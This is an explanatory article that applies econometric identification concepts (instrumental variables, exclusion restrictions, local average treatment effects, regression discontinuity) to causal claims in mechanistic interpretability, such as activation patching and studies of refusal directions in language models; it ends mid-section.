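# Identification strategies for causal claims about model internals and behavior

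## What does it mean to say that a model relies on a mechanism?

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behavior. Researchers in the field often make causal claims about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They may claim that a model completes a sentence correctly because a few of its parts copy a name from earlier in the text, or that it declines a dangerous request because an internal variable marks the request as harmful. A reliance claim is a causal claim that the unmodified model ordinarily produces a behavior by means of a named internal variable or mechanism.

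Economists have studied what evidence a causal claim needs since the early twentieth century, and they call the central requirement identification. Evidence identifies a quantity when, together with stated assumptions, it leaves only one possible value for that quantity. Some interpretability researchers now want their field to adopt this requirement, including Lin and Liu (2026) in *Position*. They audited ten papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions.

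### Transformers and the tools for studying them

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. A typical layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron, which processes each position separately. The numbers that a component produces on a given input are its activations. Each component adds its output to a running total at its position, the residual stream, and later layers take that total as their input. If x is the residual stream entering a layer with heads h₁, h₂ and so on, the attention step turns x into x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + …

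At the last position, the model converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so apart from a final rescaling, the logits are a sum of separate contributions (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024).

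Much of the evidence about these methods comes from one small task, indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied it in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Success is usually measured by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the mean difference was 3.56, and the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. A logit difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one (e^3.56 ≈ 35). Researchers still used the task in 2026, in part because the answer is a single token and the names, places and objects vary in controlled ways (*Reading Task Failure Off the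 Activations*, 2026).

Probing and activation patching are two common ways of examining a component. In probing, the researcher trains a small classifier to predict some property of the input or output from the component's activations, without changing the model's computation. Activation patching does change the computation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves an activation, then runs it on a second prompt, overwrites the same activation with the saved value, and lets the model compute everything downstream. In the name task, the saved activation might come from a sentence in which Mary gives the drink and the right answer is "John". If inserting it into the original sentence lowers the logit difference, the component carries something that distinguishes the two sentences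 and affects the answer.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, most simply by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. This disturbs all the information the activation carries, including that the text is English or that a name should come next. Patching between two similar prompts preserves most of that information, so it finds only components that respond to the difference between the prompts.

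### Effects, estimands and identification

A causal effect is the difference between what happens under one setting of a treatment and what would have happened under another, with other things equal. A patient either takes a drug or does not, so a researcher sees only one of that patient's two potential outcomes. For this reason, *A general theory of identification* (2020) treats causal inference as essentially an identification problem.

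The estimand is the exact quantity researchers want to learn, stated before any method for estimating it. An estimator is a procedure that approximates the estimand from data. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) gives the example of a coin flip that assigns people to treatment (X = 1) or no treatment (X = 0). Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with treatment and Y(0) without it, and Y is the outcome that occurs. The estimand is the average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. Because the coin flip is independent of the potential outcomes, this equals E[Y | X = 1] − E[Y | X = 0], and unlimited data would reveal both terms. The difference between the two group averages in a finite sample is an estimator of the estimand.

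The same experiment fails to identify other quantities, such as the share of patients the drug helped. Suppose half the treated patients and half the untreated patients recover. The drug may have done nothing to anyone, or it may have cured half the patients and prevented the other half from recovering. The share it helped is zero in the first case and one half in the second, but the data are identical. A larger sample would not distinguish the two cases. This is why Lewbel places identification before estimation, and he adds that identification requires a model "even in purely experimental settings". In the coin example, that model includes the assumption that the coin determined who received the drug.

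*What Is Your Estimand?* distinguishes the theoretical estimand, the quantity a theory is about, from the empirical estimand, the quantity data can reveal. Assumptions connect the two. In interpretability, the empirical estimand is often the effect of a patch or an ablation, and the theoretical estimand is about what the model does without intervention.

### Three claims about refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model uses an internal variable for harmfulness to do this. The researcher might claim that refusal can be decoded from an activation, that changing the activation changes refusal, or that the unmodified model uses the variable to refuse, which is the reliance claim.

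The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply these levels to refusal and argue that evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one. At the level of association, a probe shows that the probability of refusal varies with a layer's activation h (p(refusal | h) ≠ p(refusal)). This supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because something in an earlier layer may affect both the activation and the refusal.

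At the level of intervention, the researcher sets the activation to a chosen value h′ and compares p(refusal | do(h := h′)) with the ordinary refusal rate, where "do" marks a value the researcher imposed. A difference shows that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. According to Joshi and colleagues, it does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the result extends to new jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around refusal. A counterfactual question concerns a single case, such as what change to the activation would have made the model refuse a harmful prompt it complied with. The answer applies to that one run, and extending it to other prompts requires a structural model, which is an explicit account of how the variables determine one another.

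The claim that a model relies on a mechanism does not fit neatly into any of these levels. Joshi and colleagues read the phrase "the mechanism" as asserting both necessity (without the component, the output would have been different) and uniqueness (no other pathway does the same job). Reliance does not require uniqueness, since a model may use two pathways at once. It does require that the model use the named variable in ordinary runs, and showing what happens in one altered run does not establish that.

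Work on refusal shows that a model can encode information that a related behavior uses only in part. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on OLMo-3, an open model with released training checkpoints. The probes recovered moral content with 100 percent accuracy at all 25 stages examined. To test whether refusal depends on these moral representations, Reblitz-Richardson patched larger and larger parts of them between 42 matched pairs of requests. The effect on the model's moral judgments kept growing, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about what a single direction for harm produced. Roughly three-quarters of the causal input to refusal lay outside the moral representations. The full causal test covers only OLMo-3, and a similar swap in a Llama model suggested the opposite, that refusal there depends on broad moral content.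 Probes may therefore find similar content in two models that use it differently.

Successful interventions can also be ambiguous, because different interventions can have nearly the same effect. Earlier work had traced refusal to a single direction in activation space, a fixed pattern across the activation's numbers. Adding the pattern induced refusals, and removing it reduced them. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed eleven such directions from different sets of prompts, including harmful requests, ambiguous ones and ones beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular, was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet adding any of the eleven raised refusal of harmful and harmless prompts in nearly the same way.

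If adding any of eleven different directions works, we cannot conclude from one success that the unmodified model uses that direction. The directions may act through something they share. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have a similarity near zero, so 0.4 to 0.6 is a substantial overlap, and Joad and colleagues also found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal. They present their interventions as tests of whether the directions are relevant to refusal, and do not claim to have shown that the model relies on them to refuse.

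### Why full control leaves the question open

An interpretability researcher can rerun a model under different conditions, whereas an economist cannot rerun a graduate's life to see what they would have earned without a degree. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, call neural networks "completely closed and controlled systems", in which the usual problem of missing observations does not arise. Researchers also don't have to guess the causal graph at the level of components, because they can use the network's own graph of computations, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) does.

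Let Y(x) be the logit difference on prompt x, and let Y(x; a := v) be the logit difference on the same prompt when the researcher sets activation a to the value v. The effect of the setting is

Y(x; a := v) − Y(x).

The researcher can compute both potential outcomes for the same prompt. Averaging over a set of prompts gives a causal effect that is known almost by construction. Pearl's levels fit networks a little awkwardly here. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable, but a researcher who has completely specified an overwrite can run it on the prompt in question. It is harder to say what else should stay fixed and what the activation represents, and this still requires the structural model that Joshi and colleagues call for.

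Whether the model relies on the mechanism remains unsettled because an activation never changes alone in an unmodified run. When the prompt changes, many activations change together. To isolate one component, the researcher has to create a combination of activations that the prompt would not have produced, so the effect is measured in that altered state. Inferring reliance from this effect requires assumptions about which variable the intervention changed and the route by which the change affected the output.

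A patch usually changes more than the property the researcher has in mind. In the name task, the second prompt may change the correct name, its position in the sentence, or both. To attribute the effect to one property, the researcher must assume that the patch affected the output only through that property, which is close to what economists call an exclusion restriction.

A sufficiently precise hypothesis can reduce the problem. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that one location holds the sum of the first two. The researcher takes the activation at that location from a run on (4, 5, 6) and inserts it into a run on (1, 2, 3). Any change in the output would show that the location matters, but the hypothesis predicts that the output will be exactly 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If such predictions held for every pair of inputs, intervening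 on the location would have the same effect as intervening on the hypothesized variable. In a trained language model, Geiger and colleagues had to search for suitable locations, and the match they found was partial.

A network can respond to an intervention by producing the same answer in another way. Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 small that start copying the right name to the output when the researcher disables the heads that normally do so. The altered model then succeeds by a route that the intact model does not ordinarily use. Redundancy can also hide a component that matters. When several causes are each sufficient for an output, removing any one of them changes nothing, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that tests that remove one component at a time will systematically miss such causes. A model may therefore rely on a component even when the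 measured effect is small, and a large effect does not prove reliance.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw a related distinction between two ways an explanation can fit a model. Behavioral faithfulness requires only that the explanation and the model give the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness requires the steps of the explanation to match the model's internal activations, layer by layer. A reliance claim needs something like explanatory faithfulness, at least for the part of the computation it names.

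What a developer should do can depend on the mechanism behind a behavior. Suppose that writing a harmful request in a code changes how often a model refuses it. The code may have prevented the model from representing the request as harmful, or the representation may be intact but no longer lead to refusal. Both are plausible because Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) explains that a damaged representation calls for more or better safety data, while an intact one calls for repairing the link from the representation to refusal. Refusal rates cannot distinguish the two cases, and the paper's only internal evidence came from correlational probes, so it reports what the models did and makes no claim about the mechanism.

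## What have economists learned about instruments and exclusion restrictions?

Interpretability researchers intervene on an activation to learn about the variable it represents. Economists often have to be similarly indirect. They cannot assign the treatment they care about, so they look for something else that shifts it, which they call an instrument. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, dates the method to the 1920s and connects it to the fact that people in economic data mostly choose their own treatments. One of his examples comes from a 1951 paper by A. D. Roy, in which people choose between hunting and fishing. If each person chooses whichever brings the larger catch, fishers differ from hunters in skill as well as occupation, so comparing their average catches does not show what the hunters would have caught by fishing.

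### The ratio estimator

Suppose a charity picks half the people in a town at random and sends them a letter inviting them to a training course. The course is attended by 30 percent of the people who get the letter and 10 percent of those who don't. People who got the letter score 1 point higher on average on a later test. The charity wants to know the effect of the course, but it randomized only the letter.

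Let Z be 1 for people who got the letter and 0 for the rest, let X be 1 for people who attended, and let Y be the test score. If the course raises everyone's score by the same amount β, then Y = βX + U, where U stands for everything else that affects the score. Comparing people with and without the letter gives

E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = β(E[X | Z = 1] − E[X | Z = 0]) + (E[U | Z = 1] − E[U | Z = 0]).

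The last term is zero under two assumptions. One is as-if random assignment, meaning that nothing else that affects scores differs systematically between people with and without the letter. The other is the exclusion restriction, which requires the letter to affect scores only through attendance. The name comes from regression models: as Angrist and Pischke explain in their textbook, the researcher excludes the instrument from the equation for the outcome. The calculation also needs a first stage, which is a real effect of the instrument on the treatment. Then

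β = (E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[X | Z = 1] − E[X | Z = 0]) = 1 / (0.30 − 0.10) = 5.

This ratio is often called the Wald estimator. Researchers can check the first stage in the data, but they can't test the exclusion restriction without further assumptions, so they have to defend it with knowledge of the setting.

Now suppose the letter also prompts some people to study at home, which raises the average score by 0.2 points whether or not they attend. Only 0.8 of the 1-point difference comes from the course, so the true effect is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Randomizing the letter does not prevent this error. Imbens and Angrist (1994) warn in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* that randomly assigning an instrument does not make it valid, and *Negative Control Falsification Tests for Instrumental Variable Designs* (2023) makes the same point about randomized trials.

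The damage depends on the first stage. Imagine a duller letter that raises attendance only from 10 to 12 percent but prompts just as much study at home. With a true effect of 4, the average score rises by 4 × 0.02 + 0.2 = 0.28, and the ratio is 0.28 / 0.02 = 14. The direct effect is the same 0.2 points as before, but the error has grown from 1 to 10. In general, if γ is the instrument's direct effect and π is the first stage, the ratio equals

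β + γ/π.

*Testability of Instrumental Variables in Additive Nonlinear, Non-Constant Effects Models* (2024) derives an error of this form for a model with a continuous instrument. This is a failure of identification, so a larger sample does not shrink γ/π.

### The draft lottery

During the Vietnam War, the United States used a lottery to decide which men to draft first. Officials randomly assigned a number to each birthdate, and the Defense Department later announced a ceiling, which was 195 for men born in 1950. It could draft only men whose numbers were at or below the ceiling. The economist Joshua Angrist used the lottery to study whether military service lowered men's later earnings. Angrist (2024) recalls getting the idea in a graduate class in 1986, when Orley Ashenfelter mentioned a study comparing death rates of men with low and high lottery numbers and suggested that someone do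 the same for earnings.

Men with poor civilian prospects were probably more likely to enlist, which would bias a direct comparison of veterans' earnings with other men's. In *Lifetime Earnings and the Vietnam Era Draft Lottery*, Angrist compared draft-eligible men with ineligible men, whose earnings did not differ before the lottery. Among white men born in 1950, 35.3 percent of the eligible and 19.3 percent of the ineligible served, a difference (the first stage) of about 0.159. In 1981 the eligible men earned $488 less on average, after a correction for the cap on recorded earnings. Dividing by the first stage gives a loss of about $3,060 per veteran, or $2,196 in 1978 dollars, with a standard error of about $1,070. Few of the estimates for single years and cohorts were statistically significant. Pooling the cohorts gave a more precise estimate, a loss of $1,920 a year with a standard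 error of $576. Angrist put the loss to white veterans at around 15 percent of earnings.

The lottery assigned numbers at random, but that did not guarantee exclusion. Students could defer service, so a low number gave some men a reason to stay in college. If the extra schooling raised the eligible men's average earnings by $50, the estimate would understate the loss from service by 50 / 0.159, or about $314. Schooling that men obtained because they had served does not violate exclusion, because it is part of the effect of service. An intermediate variable violates exclusion only when the instrument affects it other than through the treatment. Angrist and Chen's *Long-term Consequences of Vietnam-era Conscription* found that service had led to more schooling, apparently through the education benefits of the GI Bill, and that veterans' earnings losses were close to zero by 2000. In 1996 Angrist,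 Imbens and Rubin returned to the question of death rates with the same instrument and examined how far their conclusions depended on the critical assumptions.

### Weak instruments

Two other concerns that economists have about instruments both arose in the debate over quarter of birth. In 1991 Angrist and Alan Krueger used it as an instrument to estimate the effect of schooling on wages. American children born early in the year typically started school at an older age, so they reached the legal leaving age after less schooling. Among men born in the 1930s, those born in the first quarter had about a tenth of a year less schooling than the others and earned about 1 percent less per week. Dividing the difference in earnings by the difference in schooling gives an estimated return of roughly 10 percent per year of schooling.

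Because the first stage is so small, even a minor violation of the exclusion restriction can bias the estimate a lot. If being born in winter lowered wages by half a percent for some other reason, such as family background, the estimated return would be too high by about 5 percentage points. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as an example of an instrument whose validity critics have contested.

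John Bound, David Jaeger and Regina Baker showed in 1995 that weak instruments can bias estimates even when exclusion holds. Some of Angrist and Krueger's estimates combined quarter of birth with year and state of birth to make well over a hundred instruments. In any finite sample, many weak instruments will predict some of the variation in schooling by chance. That variation includes the choices and advantages that the instruments were supposed to remove, so the estimate is biased toward the ordinary comparison of people with more and less schooling. Bound, Jaeger and Baker replaced the real quarters of birth with random ones, which contained no information about schooling. Even with a sample of more than 300,000 men, the estimates still looked reasonable and their standard errors did not reveal the problem.

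Researchers now routinely report the first-stage F-statistic, which measures how strongly the instruments predict the treatment relative to noise. A common rule of thumb is that it should be at least 10. *Labor Supply among Homeless Street-Paper Sellers* (2026) examines whether sellers work fewer hours on days when they earn more per hour. A simple comparison gave an elasticity of −1.04, meaning that hours fell by about 1 percent when the wage rose by 1 percent. Using temperature and precipitation as instruments for the wage gave −0.21, and using rain alone gave −0.44. Neither estimate was distinguishable from zero. The F-statistics were 2.10 and 7.96, both below 10. Bad weather may also make sellers less willing to stand outside, which would violate the exclusion restriction, and a weak first stage makes the bias from such a violation worse.

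### Looking for other routes

Weather is popular as an instrument because nobody chooses it, but it affects many things. If one study uses rain to shift voter turnout and another uses it to shift people's moods, each has documented a possible violation of the exclusion restriction that the other must rule out. In *Rain, rain, go away*, Mellon searched for such violations by reviewing 289 studies, and found 194 variables that researchers had linked to weather. Each variable is a problem for a given study only if it also affects that study's outcome. But Mellon's sensitivity analysis found that many of the links were large enough to overturn existing results.

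*Piranhas in the rain* (2020), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman about an earlier version of the paper, adds that so many large effects could hardly coexist without interfering with one another. In comments included in the post, Gaurav Sood points out that rain could be measured by amount or duration, over any number of areas, and that researchers probably choose the version with the largest F-statistic. The economist Edward Leamer had criticized this kind of specification searching decades earlier.

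Researchers can test particular routes by which an instrument might affect the outcome other than through the cause being studied, but ruling out one route leaves the others open. In 2004 Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti used rainfall as an instrument for economic growth to study civil war in Africa. They worried that rain might also keep armies apart by making roads impassable, but found no effect of rainfall on the extent of usable roads. According to a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, this test is suggestive but not definitive. The post gives the example of Zambia, where a heavy rainy season can cut off whole districts for months, and adds that bad weather makes it hard to assemble large groups.

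Violations of exclusion are also different from failures of random assignment. *Assessing Sensitivity to IV Exclusion and Exogeneity without First Stage Monotonicity* (2026) discusses a study of moviegoing that used weather as an instrument for opening-weekend attendance. People who skip a film to enjoy the sunshine may plan to see it a week later, which violates exclusion because the weather then affects later attendance by a route other than the size of the opening audience. Studios may also schedule their better films for particular seasons, in which case the weather is related to film quality and is not as good as random. Controlling for the usual weather in that week of the year may not solve this second problem if studios have more accurate forecasts.

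When no test can show whether the exclusion restriction holds, a researcher can ask how large a violation would have to be to change the conclusion. In 2012, Timothy Conley, Christian Hansen and Peter Rossi proposed a method that writes the outcome as Y = βX + γZ + U. The researcher states a range of plausible values for the direct effect γ instead of assuming that it is exactly zero. For each value, the researcher subtracts γZ from the outcome and estimates β again. The reported interval covers the results for the whole range. Alternatively, the researcher can assign probabilities to the values of γ and carry that uncertainty through to β.

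As γ rises from 0 to 0.2, the estimate from the charity's first letter drops from 5 to 4, and it falls to zero only if γ reaches 1. Over the same range, the estimate from the duller letter drops from 14 to 4. The method cannot reveal the true direct effect, and someone who chooses too narrow a range will still be overconfident. Its advantage is that a reader who disagrees about γ can see how a different value would change the estimate.

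### Whose effect does an instrument reveal?

So far we have assumed that the course has the same effect on everyone. When effects differ, the ratio is the average effect for a particular group of people, and deriving this requires a fourth assumption. Let X(1) be whether a person would attend with the letter and X(0) whether they would attend without it. These two values define four types of people. Always-takers attend with or without the letter, and never-takers attend in neither case. Compliers attend only if they get the letter, and defiers attend only if they do not.

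Under random assignment and exclusion, the difference in average outcomes is

E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = E[(X(1) − X(0)) × (Y(1) − Y(0))],

where Y(1) and Y(0) are a person's scores with and without the course. For always-takers and never-takers, X(1) − X(0) is zero, so they drop out. Compliers count positively and defiers count negatively. This can produce badly misleading results. Suppose the letter draws in 30 percent of people, each of whom gains 1 point from the course, and drives away 10 percent, each of whom would have gained 3. Attendance rises by 20 percentage points, everyone affected benefits from the course, and the average score does not change at all (0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0).

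Imbens and Angrist ruled out this cancellation with an assumption they called monotonicity, that the instrument never pushes different people in opposite directions. If there are no defiers, the difference in outcomes equals the share of compliers times their average effect, and the first stage equals the share of compliers. Their ratio is therefore

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | complier],

which Imbens and Angrist named the local average treatment effect.

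Monotonicity is plausible for the draft, since a man who would serve with a given lottery number would presumably also serve with a lower one. Imbens and Angrist describe a case where it probably fails. Applicants to a social program are randomly assigned to one of two officials, one more lenient overall than the other. Monotonicity requires the more lenient official to admit everyone the stricter one would have admitted, which is unlikely if they weigh several criteria differently. The instrument is random and probably satisfies exclusion, but without monotonicity the ratio does not identify an average effect for compliers.

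For white men born in 1950, the draft figures imply that about 19 percent were always-takers, who would have served whatever their number, and about 65 percent were never-takers. There were so many never-takers partly because military examiners rejected many men. The remaining 16 percent were compliers, and the lottery estimate applies to them. Nobody can identify individual compliers, because a man who served with a low number might be a complier or an always-taker.

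In 2010, economists debated whether such an estimate answers a useful question. Angus Deaton objected that the instrument, not the researcher, determines whose effect the study measures. A researcher may start with a policy question, choose an instrument because it is available, and end up with the average effect for a group of no particular importance. James Heckman and Sergio Urzúa argued that economists should start from the policy question and use a model of people's choices to define the effect that would answer it. They showed that when people have more than two options, an instrument can move them into one option from several others, so a single estimate combines several comparisons.

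The draft lottery illustrates the objection. The United States stopped drafting men after 1972, and its armed forces have since relied on volunteers. A government deciding how to pay volunteers needs to know how service affects people who choose it, but the lottery estimate does not apply to them. Angrist himself remarked that volunteers probably suffer less harm to their careers than draftees.

Imbens replied in *Better LATE Than Nothing*. He accepted that the local effect is often not the quantity a researcher would have chosen, but argued that the data may credibly identify this quantity and no broader one. He said researchers should report it separately from any extrapolation to other people, so that readers can judge the evidence and the extra assumptions independently. Angrist (2003) had taken a similar view in *Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Theory and Practice*, calling attempts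 to extrapolate from local effects to population effects "inherently speculative" while offering methods for doing so.

The two sides disagreed less about what an instrument identifies than about what to do when that is not the quantity of interest. Imbens's position works well if researchers keep the local result separate from the extrapolation. The criticism from Deaton and from Heckman and Urzúa is strongest when researchers ask a broad question, estimate a local effect and then treat that estimate as the answer to the broad question.

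### Covariates and aggregate treatments

Even the local interpretation is fragile in ordinary practice. Most studies adjust for covariates such as age or region, usually by two-stage least squares. The researcher predicts the treatment from the instrument and the covariates with one regression, then regresses the outcome on the predicted treatment and the same covariates. With one yes-or-no instrument and no covariates, this gives exactly the ratio above.

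Blandhol, Bonney and colleagues (2026), in *When is TSLS Actually LATE?*, proved that a two-stage least squares (TSLS) estimate with covariates is a sensible average of causal effects only if a linear regression of the instrument on the covariates exactly reproduces the instrument's average value at every combination of covariate values. They call this condition "rich covariates". It holds if the instrument is independent of the covariates, as in some experiments, or if the regression is saturated, meaning it has a separate term for every combination. Otherwise the researcher is assuming that a particular formula is correct.

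In their numerical example, a covariate takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability. The instrument is on for 80 percent of people at −1 and 1 but for only 40 percent at 0. The best straight line through these points is flat at two-thirds, so it captures none of the variation. The estimate then equals 9/7 of the compliers' effect minus 2/7 of the always-takers' effect. If treatment raises the outcome by 1/3 for compliers and by 2 for always-takers, the estimate is −1/7, which has the wrong sign even though everyone in those groups benefits and both exclusion and monotonicity hold.

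Blandhol and colleagues surveyed papers published in five leading economics journals between 2000 and 2018. Of the 99 that used two-stage least squares with covariates, five ever used a saturated specification and one used only saturated specifications, yet 30 described their results in the language of compliers or local effects. They also reanalyzed thirteen empirical studies and found strong evidence that the local interpretation was far from accurate. Saturation is often impractical because it requires many terms, but researchers can test whether their specification fits or use machine learning to adjust for covariates more flexibly.

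A further difficulty concerns the treatment. "A year of schooling" covers many things, and an extra year of kindergarten may not do the same for wages as an extra year of high school. Angrist and Imbens (1995), in *Two stage least squares estimation of average causal effects*, showed that when the treatment has many levels, the estimate is a weighted average of the effects of single steps. Tsao and colleagues consider what happens when the treatment is a sum of distinct components that the researcher does not observe. In their linear model, the treatment is A = α₁A₁ + … + αₖAₖ, the instrument shifts component j by δⱼ, and a unit of that component changes the outcome by βⱼ. The instrument then estimates

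(β₁δ₁ + … + βₖδₖ) / (α₁δ₁ + … + αₖδₖ).

The estimate depends on which components of the treatment the instrument shifts. Suppose there are two kinds of schooling, early and late, which count equally toward the total. A year of early schooling raises wages by 1 unit and a year of late schooling raises them by 2. An instrument that adds equal amounts of both gives an estimate of 1.5, and one that adds only late schooling gives 2. If a government then funds an extra year of kindergarten, wages will rise by 1. Each number is correct for its own mix of early and late schooling, so "the effect of a year of schooling" has no single value until someone specifies the mix.

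Tsao and colleagues found that the estimate is reliable in two situations. In the first, every component has the same effect in proportion to its weight in the total, so the mixture does not matter. In the second, the policy changes the components in the same proportions as the instrument did, which they consider an extraordinary coincidence unless someone has detailed knowledge of the components. In all other cases, the error can be arbitrarily large.

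They also proved that, when the variables are Gaussian, data from an aggregate treatment can be indistinguishable from data in which the instrument has a direct effect on the outcome. Tsao and colleagues argue that remedies for exclusion violations, such as the sensitivity analysis above, generally do not carry over to aggregate treatments, because the size of the necessary correction depends on which intervention the researcher has in mind. This ambiguity remains even if the researcher can randomize the aggregate directly.

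### A regression discontinuity in a tokenizer

Some econometric designs apply directly to language models. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) uses one to measure how much having a subword in a model's vocabulary changes the probability the model assigns to the text that subword represents. For example, a tokenizer might represent "hello" as a single subword, or as "he" followed by "llo". A perfect model would give the text the same probability in both cases.

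Comparing subwords in the vocabulary with those outside it does not answer this, because tokenizers select subwords largely by frequency, so the two groups differ systematically. A researcher also cannot present the same word to one model in both forms, because the model saw only one of them in training. Training a separate model for each possible vocabulary would be too expensive and would measure the average effect across those models instead of the effect in a particular one.

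Lesci and colleagues therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and below a threshold that determines treatment. Byte-pair encoding, a common method for building a vocabulary, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new subword until the vocabulary reaches a size set by the developer. Running the algorithm past that point also ranks the subwords that narrowly missed inclusion. This rank is the running variable, and the vocabulary size, 32,000 in the main experiment, is the cutoff. The cutoff fully determines which subwords are included, so there are no always-takers or never-takers and no need to divide by a first stage.

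The identifying assumption is continuity at the cutoff. Y₁ is the average log-probability of a subword's text when the subword is in the vocabulary, and Y₀ is the average when it is not. The expected values of Y₁ and Y₀ must each change smoothly with rank as it passes 32,000. Subwords ranked just inside and just outside the cutoff should otherwise be similar, so any jump in the observed log-probability there is the effect of inclusion.

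Developers rarely publish the subwords that missed the cutoff, so Lesci and colleagues trained their own models. For a 57-million-parameter model, they fitted lines to the log-probabilities of subwords in a window of 5,000 around the cutoff. The estimated log-probability was −7.72 with the subword in the vocabulary and −10.60 without it. This difference of 2.88 nats (natural-log units) means that inclusion made the same text roughly 17 times as probable. In an 850-million-parameter model, the effect was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7. During training of the small model, the effect fell sharply at first and then slowly grew, even as the model improved.

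Rank takes only whole-number values, so continuity is an approximation. The estimate also depends on how the researcher fits the trend on each side. It was unstable with windows smaller than 500 subwords but stabilized with at least 1,000 on each side, and more flexible curves gave similar estimates. Like the draft lottery, the design identifies a local effect, in this case for subwords near the cutoff. Lesci and colleagues suggest the effect may extend to subwords farther away, because the fitted trends were almost flat, but they tested mostly small models trained on English. The jump is the tokenizer's effect on the trained model as a whole, and tracing it to particular attention heads or layers would require interventions inside the network.

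## What quantity does activation patching measure?

Activation patching can copy an activation between two prompts in either direction. The two directions measure different causal effects, and for some attention heads the results have opposite signs.

### Two prompts and four outputs

In the name task, the clean input a is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The corrupted input a′ has the same structure but three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues built their corrupted sentences this way so that no name repeats and no single name is the right answer. M is the component under study, such as an attention head, and Y is the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" on either input.

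Mediation analysis asks how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and its notation suits patching well. Y(a, M(a′)) is the output on input a when M takes the value it has on a′. An ordinary run on a gives Y(a, M(a)), or Y(a) for short. A complete experiment has four runs:

1. Run the model on a, save M(a) and record Y(a).
2. Run the model on a′, save M(a′) and record Y(a′).
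3. Run the model on a′ again, overwrite M with M(a) and record Y(a′, M(a)). This is denoising.
4. Run the model on a again, overwrite M with M(a′) and record Y(a, M(a′)). This is noising.

The denoising effect is the amount by which the clean activation raises the output of the corrupted run:

Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′).

The noising effect is the amount by which the corrupted activation lowers the output of the clean run:

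Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)).

The noising effect minus the denoising effect is the interaction effect:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′).

A positive INT means that the clean activation contributes more when the rest of the model is also processing the clean input. Patching in only one direction cannot reveal INT. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, describes patching as two prompts and three runs, but measuring INT requires four runs.

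Statisticians call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect, but their use of "natural indirect effect" varies. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) uses it for the denoising effect, while *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) uses it for the noising effect.

### An OR circuit and an AND circuit

Suppose M and the rest of the model each send a signal of 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. An OR circuit outputs 1 if either signal is 1, while an AND circuit outputs 1 only if both are.

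| | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Y(a) | 1 | 1 |
| Y(a′, M(a)) | 1 | 0 |
| Y(a, M(a′)) | 1 | 0 |
| Y(a′) | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising effect | 1 | 0 |
| Noising effect | 0 | 1 |
| INT | −1 | +1 |

Heimersheim and Nanda use the same two gates to explain why denoising and noising are not symmetric. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behavior, and noising tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain that behavior. M is sufficient but not necessary in the OR circuit, and necessary but not sufficient in the AND circuit.

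Concluding much from a null result in one direction is therefore risky. According to *PatchLens*, if inserting an activation from the prompt with the behavior of interest leaves the other prompt's output unchanged, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. That inference fails in the AND circuit, because M carries the information but it has no effect unless the other signal is also present.

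A large denoising effect can also mislead, because a late activation already contains the results of earlier computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back the whole behavior, because its clean activation already reflects the head's copying. Noising finds the neuron too, but it also finds the head and the two word embeddings, which denoising misses.

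### Why mediation is harder to study in people

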